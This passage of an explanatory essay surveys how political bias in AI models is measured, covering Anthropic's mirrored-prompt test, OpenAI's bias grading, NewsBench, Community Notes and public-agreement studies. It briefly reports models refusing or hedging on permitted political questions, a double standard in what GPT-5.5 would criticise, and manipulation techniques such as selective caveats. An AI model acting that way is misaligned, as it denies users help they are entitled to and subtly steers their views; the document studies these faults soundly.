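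The practice continued in February 2014, when a BBC radio program on flooding paired Brian Hoskins, a climate scientist, with Nigel Lawson, a former finance minister who doubted the science. The BBC's complaints unit later ruled that the program had wrongly put the two men's views on an equal footing. Lawson returned in August 2017 and said that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years, although they had risen. The presenter did not challenge him. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, ruled in 2018 that the BBC had broken its rules on accuracy.

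Separating fact from opinion would not have prevented the problem in 2014, because listeners knew which man held which view. The format misled them by suggesting that informed people were evenly divided.

In September 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need a climate change denier for balance, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny the score of last Saturday's football match. Skeptics could still debate how fast the climate would change or what governments should do. This sensibly combines the two rules, applying due weight to settled facts and something closer to equal space to open questions of policy, but the BBC first had to decide which questions were settled.

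Due weight can fail too, when experts are more confident than their evidence justifies. A newsroom that applied it before PolitiFact withdrew its verdict on the origin of COVID-19 would have given the laboratory theory almost no space. Due weight is still the better default on questions researchers have studied for decades, such as climate change, but it is less reliable in the first months of a pandemic or a war.

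### Anthropic's mirrored questions

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tests for bias by comparing two answers instead of measuring the space within one. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the method, and Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* gives the details:

1. The researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics in American politics. The two requests in a pair have the same form but take opposite sides. One might ask for an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for the Republicans'.
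2. The model answers each request separately.
3. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and decides whether one is better or they are similarly helpful.
4. The pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50 percent.
5. The judge also scores each answer for refusals and for how far it acknowledges opposing arguments.

In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic published the questions and the judge's instructions so others could repeat the test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the questions on newer models and reported 91 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90 for GPT-5.5, 82 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53 for Grok 4.3. Some of Grok's drop may come from differences in how the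 two teams ran the test.

A judge using this method doesn't need to know which healthcare policy is better. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, anyone can see the difference. Comparing answers can also expose a double standard when each answer might seem reasonable alone. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when Phan and colleagues asked it to criticize Christianity, but when they asked it to criticize Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered to discuss specific laws and movements instead.

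Comparing two answers can't reveal faults that they share. A model that refuses every political request, or invents statistics for both parties, still treats the parties equally. Phan and colleagues therefore grade how well the two answers match in tone and, separately, how helpful each answer is. A model that hedges everything does well on tone and badly on helpfulness, and one that argues whatever the user wants does the reverse. GPT-5.5 scored 38 percent for tone and 76 percent for helpfulness. The helpfulness score is an average over individual answers, although the researchers call it a measure of consistency. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would get 50 percent, the same as one that half helped both.

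GPT-5.5 looks fair on Anthropic's questions, where it scores 90 percent, but poor on tone, where it scores 38 percent. Phan and colleagues used different questions and a judge that checked for 38 manipulation techniques, such as selective caveats. Anthropic acknowledges that fewer models will count as even-handed if a test covers more features, and says it chose a "happy medium." A score of 90 percent therefore depends on how large a difference the judge overlooks, and doesn't mean that a model is unbiased in 90 percent of cases.

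The choice of judge also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of the pairs, compared with 85 percent in a similar test with human graders. But most pairs were even-handed, and Anthropic's reported kappa of 0.55 implies that the two models would agree on about 82 percent by chance. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

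### When the two sides deserve different answers

Mirrored questions work as a test only if both questions should get equally good answers. That assumption is reasonable for arguments for and against a higher minimum wage. But suppose one user asks what research shows that vaccines cause autism, and another asks what research shows that they don't. An honest assistant can give the second user several large studies but has to tell the first that good research doesn't support the claim. Anthropic's judge compares the strength of the evidence in some kinds of answers, so it could rate this honest pair as biased unless it also accounts for what the research shows.

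Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus." The BBC's rule is similar, and both require someone to decide where consensus exists. *AI’s Political Architecture* argues that this same decision, about when the pursuit of truth requires a model to take a stance, is central to the dispute over AI bias, and that ordinary Americans should have a voice in making it.

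The problem is less obvious when researchers pair people or institutions. Phan and colleagues pair Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and socialism with capitalism, because the members of each pair occupy similar roles on opposite sides. Nobody would expect equally harsh answers about abuse of power for Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter. Whoever chooses a pair has to believe the two records are similar enough for a difference in tone to indicate bias.

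Researchers can avoid this by inventing the facts. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used legally equivalent scenarios about different countries, so a model had no legal reason to treat one more harshly. All seven models tested treated countries less evenly in the main pairs than in control pairs. The difference ranged from 0.50 points on the bias scale for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. This is good evidence of a double standard, but real wars aren't equivalent in this way, so a test with invented facts can't show whether an assistant's different treatment of Israel and Iran is unfair.

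Training a model to pass such tests can build the problem into the model. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, partly by rewarding answers that fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, both written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model's score on Anthropic's questions rose from 82 to 98 percent. But the midpoint has the same weakness as the center of the Political Compass. The researchers acknowledge that if one sample is more extreme than the other, the midpoint moves toward it.

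### OpenAI's five faults

OpenAI grades answers one at a time. Its test from October 2025 has four steps:

1. Staff chose 100 topics and wrote five questions on each, from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one.
2. They wrote reference answers to show what an objective reply looks like.
3. They defined five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a valid reason.
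4. GPT-5, in its slower "thinking" mode, scored each answer from 0 for no bias to 1 for extreme bias.

The older models, GPT-4o and o3, had worst scores of 0.107 and 0.138, where lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Even the reference answers didn't score 0. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in everyday use show political bias. That number is small partly because most questions aren't about politics. If one answer in 100 were about politics, up to 1 percent of the political answers could be biased under the same estimate.

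Applying the definition of selective coverage requires judging which viewpoints are legitimate, as equal space and due weight also do. An answer is at fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for one side. A judge who considers a viewpoint illegitimate will not penalize an answer for omitting it. OpenAI published only a simplified version of the judge's instructions, which doesn't explain how to decide whether a viewpoint is legitimate.

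One of the charged questions also includes the factual claim that children are dying as they seek asylum at the American border, and the other includes the claim that the country is "being invaded." An assistant has to decide how accurate each claim is before it can treat the two questions alike.

### NewsBench's five kinds of prompt

NewsBench, which has a different standard of neutrality for each type of prompt, uses five types. The examples below are invented.

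| Type | Example | What NewsBench expects |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | When did the bombing of Iran begin? | No published rule, but presumably a direct answer |
| Directed | Write a speech defending the strikes. | A speech that makes the case, since refusing is a failure |
| Loaded | Why did Trump bomb Iran to distract from his troubles at home? | A correction of any false premise, without overcorrecting |
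| Normative | Should the United States have bombed Iran? | A balanced account that doesn't steer the reader |
| Open-ended | What should I make of the war? | No appeal to "nuance" unless the answer shows real complexity |

Sorting the prompts is better than applying a single rule, because a one-sided speech is a good answer to someone who asked for one but not to someone who asked whether the war was right. Goldfarb and colleagues add that each rule comes with examples of passing and failing answers, and with tests in which the grader substitutes or removes words. A grader could presumably swap the parties' names in a sentence and see whether it still seemed fair.

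To apply the rule for loaded prompts, a grader must take a view of the facts before reading the answer. A grader who is sure that Trump wanted a distraction will see the example in the table as a factual question. One who trusts the administration will see a false premise that the assistant must correct. A more cautious grader will want the assistant to say that the suspicion is unproven. All three would be following the rule, but they would give the same answer different marks.

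The rule against false equivalence has the same difficulty. An assistant breaks it by treating a claim with weak evidence as equal to one with strong evidence. For example, an assistant might write, "Some researchers think the virus came from a laboratory, while others think it came from animals." A grader who thinks the evidence is divided will call this balanced. A grader who thinks the evidence clearly favors animals will call it false equivalence, and would have accepted an answer that left out the laboratory theory as accurate. The wording alone can't settle which grader is right.

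A judge's final verdict is either that an answer is approximately neutral or that it isn't. Failing answers go through a second set of rules, which label them left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. Wilde and colleagues report these results for May 2026:

| Model | Answers that passed | Lean of failing answers with a clear direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each one right |
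| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each one right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each one right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each one left |

The ratios exclude the answers that passed, so they make the slant sound more dramatic than it is. If every failing GPT-5.5 answer had a clear direction, about 24 percent of all its answers would lean left and 1.5 percent would lean right. Experts also found direction harder to judge than neutrality. Their agreement on direction was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, just below the 0.67 that Forum AI set as its minimum.

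The judges assess lean partly by which premises an assistant accepts or overcorrects, so the ratios depend on which premises the judges consider false. Outsiders can't check this while the full flowcharts are private. Yet Goldfarb and colleagues write that Forum AI publishes its standards and withholds only its test prompts, to stop companies from training on them. Forum AI could publish the flowcharts without revealing the prompts, and readers could then see how it treats a premise that is disputed but not false.

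### Can anyone be neutral?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that no assistant can be fully neutral but that developers can approximate neutrality. Jillian Fisher later co-wrote both of Forum AI's papers, in which the judges' best verdict is "approximate neutrality."

The philosophical part of the argument is that there is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position. Silence favors whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. The technical part is that people choose the training data and rate the answers, and their biases influence the model. Models also answer partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a biased answer.

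Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate political neutrality. An assistant can refuse a question, avoid it by saying something related, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its answer as biased. A developer can make a system treat all users and topics alike, adapt it to each user's politics, or publish its biases. Across the industry, users can choose among many systems with different biases.

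The paper acknowledges that presenting all reasonable viewpoints can make weak ones look credible, and that people disagree about what is reasonable. It offers a decision tree for choosing an approximation, but concedes that the tree has trouble with the question "Is climate change caused by human activity?" The paper's test shows how caution can become false balance. It turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions of opinion and specified in advance that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 65 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69 percent of its answers and avoided the question in another 17 percent. Both models are long out of date, but the test still shows that a grader can call Claude's answers too cautious only by treating human rights as settled.

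The best reply to the impossibility argument is that it sets the standard too high. An election official isn't neutral about democracy but can still count both parties' votes by the same rule. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept the values it rests on, such as tolerance. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible and thought we should abandon it. An assistant could therefore be neutral in the sense that matters if it followed rules that both sides had reason to accept, even if one side gained more from them.

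If no neutral point exists, it isn't clear what a developer who tries to approximate neutrality is approaching. We can approach a perfect vacuum without ever reaching one because we know what it would be and can measure the remaining air. The eight techniques also conflict with each other. A system that treats all users alike can't also adapt to each user's politics, and one that adapts may just tell people what they want to hear. Developers would do better to name the specific kind of fairness they want, such as equal help for both parties' supporters, and measure that.

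This reply works well for mirrored requests but less well for omission. Vote counters have a rule for which ballots to count, but assistants have no accepted rule for how much history to include in an answer about Iran. If an assistant begins with the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018, it can add one sentence saying that defenders of the war would begin with the embassy seizure in 1979, so that readers can see the starting point was a choice.

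## Whether people of opposing politics agree on the standards

People on both sides of a dispute may have good reason to accept a process standard and still reject it. Researchers have measured three kinds of agreement, and people often cite evidence of one as if it were evidence of another. Suppose that a supporter and a critic of the Iran war both read ChatGPT's answer about it, which relied entirely on Al Jazeera:

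- They agree on the standard if both accept that an answer should use independent sources.
- They agree on its application if both think that Al Jazeera is independent, or both think it isn't.
- They agree on the verdict if both think the answer is good, or both think it is bad.

People can agree in one of these ways but not the others. The supporter and the critic might both reject the answer for different reasons, the supporter because Qatar funds Al Jazeera and the critic because a single outlet is never enough. Or they might share the standard but disagree about how to apply it, as NewsGuard and its critics do. Process standards depend mostly on agreement about application, because almost nobody opposes reliable sources in the abstract and two people can reach the same verdict by accident.

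### Values in the abstract

The Media Insight Project, run by the American Press Institute and the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, asked 2,727 American adults in late 2019 about five values that many journalists consider fundamental. In the results, published in 2021, only "factualism," the idea that more facts bring people closer to the truth, had majority support, at 67 percent. Twenty-nine percent supported exposing society's problems as a way to solve them, and 11 percent supported all five values.

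Support for these values was more closely related to people's moral instincts than to their party. People who cared most about loyalty and authority were warier of journalists acting as watchdogs, even after the researchers controlled for partisanship and ideology. These results are mildly encouraging for process standards, although the 11 percent who supported all of the values tended to be liberal.

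The low percentages are largely due to the scoring, as Nieman Lab's *No, Americans haven’t abandoned journalism values like transparency and oversight* (2021) points out. The researchers wrote four statements for each value, two for supporters to agree with and two for them to disagree with. They counted people as supporters only if, on average, they agreed with the first pair and disagreed with the second. For example, 72 percent agreed that a society has to expose its problems before it can solve them, and only 6 percent disagreed. But 67 percent also agreed that celebrating what is right makes a society stronger, which counted against them even though a person can reasonably believe both statements.

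Nieman Lab is right that the headline figures make Americans look more hostile to journalism than they are. But the same answers show that support weakens once somebody names an exception. On transparency, 69 percent agreed that it is usually better for the public to know than for things to be secret, and 49 percent agreed that the need for secrecy sometimes outweighs the public's right to know, so at least 18 percent agreed with both. Two of these people could agree on the principle and still disagree about whether any particular secret should be kept.

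The survey is only indirect evidence about AI answers, because its questions on transparency were about secrets, not citations, and it took place three years before ChatGPT appeared. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) provide more direct evidence. They analyzed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent.

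People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the AI to cite its sources or follow expert consensus. Others wanted all sides so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. An answer about vaccines that follows the medical consensus would satisfy people who trust experts but could look like censorship to people who want unpopular truths. In a sample of real conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found a user who asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and considered the accurate replies propaganda.

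About 18 percent of the participants objected to an AI that was biased or tried to influence them. Those who named a bias disagreed about its direction, with some complaining of a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and others of a white, male, Eurocentric one. The researchers didn't include political affiliation in their analysis, so they can't show whether people on the left and right define truthfulness differently. The participants also wrote only a few sentences each, so someone who didn't mention sources may still have wanted them.

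### Trust in news outlets

The best-known study of whether Democrats and Republicans trust the same outlets is now mostly of historical interest. Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked two samples of Americans (1,010 and 970 people) how much they trusted 60 news sites, and reported the answers in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*. According to *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, 20 were mainstream outlets, 22 were hyperpartisan sites and 18 published fake news.

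Both parties trusted the mainstream outlets far more than the rest. CJR's *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (2019) reports scores from the second sample on a scale from 0 to 1. Republicans gave CNN only 0.34, but that was still higher than the 0.27 they gave Breitbart. Democrats gave Fox News 0.34 and Crooks and Liars, a left-wing site, 0.19. The parties disagreed much more about mainstream outlets than about fake ones, mostly because Republicans trusted the mainstream less, except for Fox News, which they rated at 0.55.

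When Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. But averaging can hide disagreement between the parties. An outlet that Democrats rate at 0.60 and Republicans at 0.30 gets the same average as one that both rate at 0.45. And since 40 of the 60 sites were hyperpartisan or fake, people could come close to the fact-checkers' ratings just by telling those sites from real newspapers, which is a useful skill but doesn't help a grader choose between CNN and Fox News.

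Some of the agreement also came from people's unfamiliarity with the sites. People tended to distrust sites they had never heard of, usually correctly. Republicans who knew the hyperpartisan sites gave them an average trust rating of 0.45, compared with 0.40 for mainstream ones. When Pennycook and Rand left out ratings from people who didn't know a site, the crowd became much worse at identifying unreliable sites. An AI company that asked only well-informed partisans to rate sources might therefore get less agreement.

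### What persuades the other side on Community Notes

Newer and much larger evidence comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X. Users write short notes, usually with a link to a source, about posts that may be misleading. Other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X originally displayed a note if a high enough proportion of raters liked it. As *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes, X then replaced this majority rule with a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It predicts each rating roughly like this:

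rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The algorithm estimates the positions from past ratings, and they correspond closely to left and right. If one rater is at −1 and another at +1, a note with a position of 0.4 will get 0.4 less from the first rater and 0.4 more from the second, and the algorithm attributes that difference to their politics. Publication depends instead on the note's helpfulness, which is the same for both raters.

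A published Community Note is evidence that people who usually disagree have reached the same verdict. Raters can tick reasons for their verdict, including high-quality sources and neutral language, according to *Community Notes* (2025). These are process standards, and millions of ratings show how people use them.

Raters prefer notes that cite sources. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, studied 41,128 notes from October 2022 to June 2023. The odds that a rater found a note helpful were 2.7 times as high if the note had a link. If half of raters would find a note without a link helpful, about 73 percent would find a similar note with a link helpful. No other feature they measured made as much difference.

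The raters didn't rank sources the way most experts would. Links to fact-checkers were associated with more helpful votes, links to social media posts with almost as many, and links to scientific papers with fewer. This ranking may be more reasonable than it seems, because a post is the best evidence of what somebody posted, and few people can check a claim against a scientific paper in the time they spend on a note.

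Solovev and Pröllochs found that notes citing strongly partisan sites on either side did worse, and they conclude that the system successfully penalizes one-sidedness. The penalty was larger for left-leaning sites than for right-leaning ones, but *Who Checks the Checkers?* (2024) reports that notes with center or left-leaning sources got more agreement than notes with right-leaning ones. Neither finding settles whether the two sides agree. Solovev and Pröllochs pooled everyone's votes, so a source could do well because the side with more raters liked it.

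The results in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) are less encouraging. The paper separates raters whose outlook is similar to a note's from those whose outlook differs. Similar raters leaned toward a positive rating by about the same amount whether the note cited high-quality sites (0.161) or low-quality ones (0.155). Dissimilar raters leaned slightly negative even on notes that cited high-quality sites (−0.047).

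Left versus right may not be the only division that matters. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analyzed 212.9 million ratings of notes on X and found a second division among raters, largely independent of party, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had many ratings and barely divided left from right, the share that X published fell from 71.5 to 11.7 percent as disagreement along this second division grew.

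Rules about source quality usually favor institutions such as courts, universities and health agencies, so whether people agree on them may depend on trust in institutions as well as party. A Democrat and a Republican who both trust the CDC might agree on every source in an answer about vaccines, while two Republicans who disagree about the CDC might agree on none. A panel with equal numbers from each party could miss this division if everyone on it trusted institutions.

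### AI-written notes and their raters

X now lets AI systems write notes too, so researchers can see how people of different politics react to sourced claims from an AI. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer that searched the web, decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. They told it to look for sources from across the political spectrum. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it published 1,614 notes, which X labeled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

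Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average. If a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the AI notes led by about 0.10 among neutral raters, almost as much among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

Raters also thought the AI notes had better sources. On posts with both kinds of note, an average of 58 percent of those who found an AI note at least somewhat helpful ticked "good sources," compared with 51 percent for human notes. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes and the BBC in 4.2 percent, while human writers cited each in less than 2 percent and often linked to X itself. If right-leaning raters still distrust mainstream outlets, as Republicans did in Pennycook and Rand's surveys, that distrust could explain why the better sources impressed them less. But Li and Bakker didn't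 break down the ticked reasons by politics, so right-leaning raters may have disliked something else, such as the AI label.

Some sources seem to help notes win agreement across political lines. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, reports that X displayed 8.3 percent of all proposed notes but 12 percent of those that cited fact-checkers. The figures come from a study of more than 1,175,000 notes from 2024, described in Maldita.es' *Faster and more useful* (2025). Maldita.es is a fact-checking organization, so it presumably wants people to cite fact-checkers. The difference may also arise because fact-checkers choose clearly false claims, which both sides can reject without much trust in the fact-checker.

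The Community Notes that X publishes are not a representative sample of disputes. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, looked at widely shared false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024 and found that only 10 percent received a visible note. It warns that a system that waits for consensus may fail to address controversial subjects. An AI company that used Community Notes to learn which sources both sides accept would therefore have the least evidence on controversial topics, where it needs that evidence most.

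Bridging also can't detect omissions, as *Community Notes* observes. Both sides may find a note helpful because neither knows what it left out.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues tested directly whether people of opposing politics agree in their verdicts on AI answers to political questions. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and took 10 questions on each from Reddit. Five AI models answered every question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about tradeoffs. The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans, who each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer about each issue. The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

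The researchers define the ideal neutral answer as the one with maximum equal approval. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval that answer y gets from each side. First, they discard any answer if another one pleases one side more and the other side at least as much. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The ideal answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

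y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y on the Pareto frontier

The rule needs the frontier because equal approval alone is easy to achieve. An answer that insulted everybody would get equally low approval from both sides.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
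| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

If these were the scores for a single question, Grok's answer would not be on the frontier despite its tiny gap, because both sides prefer the balanced answer. The other five would be on the frontier, and the balanced answer would win with a gap of 0.01. When the researchers worked out the actual results issue by issue, the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20.

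The scores are averages on a five-point scale, where 0.5 means neither approval nor disapproval and 0.75 means approval. A score of 0.68 therefore indicates mild approval, not that 68 percent of people liked the answer.

Both conservatives and liberals gave a balanced answer only about 8 percent less approval than one that argued just their own side. But the drop varied by issue. It was 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to the other side appearing at all.

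Some participants complained of false balance. One wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." This person objected to the standard itself, not to how the answer described the other side. But such complaints were uncommon, and people strongly disliked balanced answers less often than any other kind.

The study is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same answer, but weaker evidence that they share a process standard. Participants also rated whether the answer was fair, whether it was biased and whether it included their view, and all of these ratings rose and fell together. Participants seem to have been reporting one general feeling about the answer in several ways.

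Participants rated answers that argued only their own side about as fair as answers that gave both sides, with an average difference of 2 percent or less. Anyone applying fairness as a process standard should have rated the balanced answers much higher. But each participant saw only one answer per issue. Graders who read both versions side by side might notice what the one-sided answer left out.

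The study also covers only questions of value, and it measures approval, not accuracy. If an answer invented a flattering statistic for each side, both sides might approve of it. Stray and colleagues expect that people would object to misleading arguments from their opponents, which would push answers toward the truth, but they leave this for future research. Their results don't show that people who accept human-caused climate change and people who deny it would approve of the same account of the evidence.

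### Agreement that the models lean left

Americans of both parties also agree, to a surprising extent, about which way AI answers lean. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 10,007 people to judge the slant of paired answers from 24 models on 30 political questions. Hall is the political economist who argues for judging AI by its process. Across 180,126 assessments, participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. According to Stanford's business school, participants saw a left-wing slant in nearly every model's answers on 18 of the 30 questions.

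Democrats' agreement makes this more persuasive than complaints from Republicans alone would be. People with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. If that effect alone explained the responses, Democrats would have seen a slant to the right.

Even so, the two parties may have had different reasons for the verdict they agreed on. A Republican might have noticed a missing argument, while a Democrat might have recognized a familiar phrase. People can also see a slant in a correct statement of fact if one party says it more often. An assistant that tried to remove every perceived slant might hedge about whether humans are warming the climate.

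The researchers also told models to be neutral. Participants then saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. But the neutral answers expressed more ambivalence, which improves an answer about gun control but is a fault when the question has a known answer. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), people rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The companies have since replaced the models that were rated.

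### How often trained experts agree

Forum AI's NewsBench provides the most detailed figures on agreement about application, although its raters were trained experts and not members of the public. It measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts judge whether each of 10 outlets is state-controlled. Both say yes to two outlets and no to seven, and they disagree about one, so the observed disagreement is 1/10, or 0.10. Together they gave 5 yes labels and 15 no labels. The chance that two labels drawn at random from these 20 would differ is 2 × (5/20) × (15/19), or about 0.39. Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.39, or about 0.75.

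Suppose they had both said no to nine outlets and again disagreed about one. They would still agree on 90 percent of the outlets, but only one of the 20 labels would be a yes. The expected disagreement would be 0.10, the same as the observed disagreement, so alpha would be 0. Two people who say no to almost everything will agree most of the time without showing that they can recognize a state-controlled outlet.

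Wilde and colleagues report these values from their final tests, with the range of statistical uncertainty for each:

| What the experts judged | Alpha | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Whether the source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Whether a claim is true | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

Experts agreed much more about what type of source an answer cited than about whether its claims were true, which seems to be strong evidence for process standards. A company that wants consistent grades would do better to ask whether a claim comes from a court ruling or a blog than whether it is correct.

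The contrast is weaker than it looks. The experts disagreed about truth mostly because they differed over how strictly to read a claim, and clearer instructions might fix some of that. Revising the guidelines had already raised alpha for source types from 0.74 to 0.82 on an earlier set of sources. Alpha also overstates the disagreement about truth. About 20 percent of the claims in the test were unsupported. If the experts called about the same share false, an alpha of 0.39 would mean that they agreed on roughly 80 percent of the claims.

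Agreement was also weaker where the standard is politically sensitive. Sorting sources by type rarely involves politics, since a Republican and a Democrat can both recognize a journal article. Deciding whether a government controls a broadcaster is often political, and alpha for that judgment fell from 0.93 on the earlier set to 0.69 on the final one. The samples were small, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

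More importantly, none of these figures measures agreement between people of opposing politics. Three people who all voted for the same party could reach an alpha of 1 by following the same guidelines. Forum AI wrote its guidelines with its experts and revised them until agreement stabilized. The experts who labeled the final set of sources hadn't helped write the guidelines, but they followed them. If the guidelines name Al Jazeera as an example of a state-controlled outlet, as the published definition does, then agreement about Al Jazeera shows only that the experts followed the guidelines.

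Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that people would lose confidence in a panel that seemed to represent one viewpoint, and say their panels include a range of professional and intellectual perspectives. But they don't report the experts' politics or compare agreement within and between parties. Expertise doesn't guarantee impartiality, because well-informed partisans are about as likely as anyone else to classify statements as fact or opinion in ways that favor their own party. Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news articles, has at least three analysts, balanced between left, right and center, read each article, according to *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*.

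Readers can miss a partisan split, even on a balanced panel, if the organizers report only one number for agreement. For example, two Democrats and two Republicans might judge whether sources are independent. If any two people from the same party disagree on 5 percent of the sources and any two from opposite parties disagree on 15 percent, the average disagreement is about 12 percent, because four of the six possible pairs cross party lines. If half of all the labels are "independent," alpha is about 0.77, which is higher than NewsBench's figure for neutrality, even though people from opposite parties disagree three times as often as people from the same party.

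Forum AI could check for this by asking its experts about their politics and reporting the disagreement within and between parties separately. It could also ask Democrats and Republicans who have never seen the guidelines, including some who distrust institutions, to judge the same sources. If they still agreed about Al Jazeera, NPR and Fox News, process standards would have the support their defenders hope for. If they agreed only after training, Forum AI would have shown that people can learn its standard, but would still have to persuade the public to accept it.

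## Whether answers that meet the standards are more often true

Even if Democrats and Republicans agreed about every source, the standard they agreed on might be unrelated to the truth. Someone still has to test premise 4, that good process makes true answers more likely.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are accurate. A process test passes 90 percent of the accurate answers and 60 percent of the inaccurate ones.

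| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 630 | 180 | 810 |
| Fail | 70 | 120 | 190 |

Before seeing the test result, a reader should be 70 percent confident that any one answer is accurate. That confidence should rise to 630/810, or about 78 percent, if the answer passes and fall to 70/190, or about 37 percent, if it fails. Failing changes the reader's confidence much more than passing does, because most inaccurate answers also pass.

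In odds, the form used in Goldman's newspaper example, the reader starts at 7 to 3 that an answer is accurate. The test passes 90 percent of accurate answers and 60 percent of inaccurate ones, so a pass multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises them to 3.5 to 1. If the test also passed 90 percent of inaccurate answers, a pass would be no evidence of accuracy, however sensible the test looked.

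To estimate the two pass rates, researchers have to grade the same answers separately for process and accuracy. Forum AI did this with NewsBench.

### Source scores and false claims

In May 2026, Wilde and colleagues used NewsBench to test four models with web search. AI judges scored the sources, split each answer into individual claims, and looked for false ones.

| Model | Average source score | Answers with no false claims | Claims per answer | Average share of claims that were false |
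|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

Claude had the best sources, but about 41 percent of its answers contained at least one false claim. GPT-5.5 ranked third on sources but was by far the most accurate. Wilde and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report sourcing and accuracy separately, which is good advice. However, the table can't show whether good sourcing makes an answer more likely to be true.

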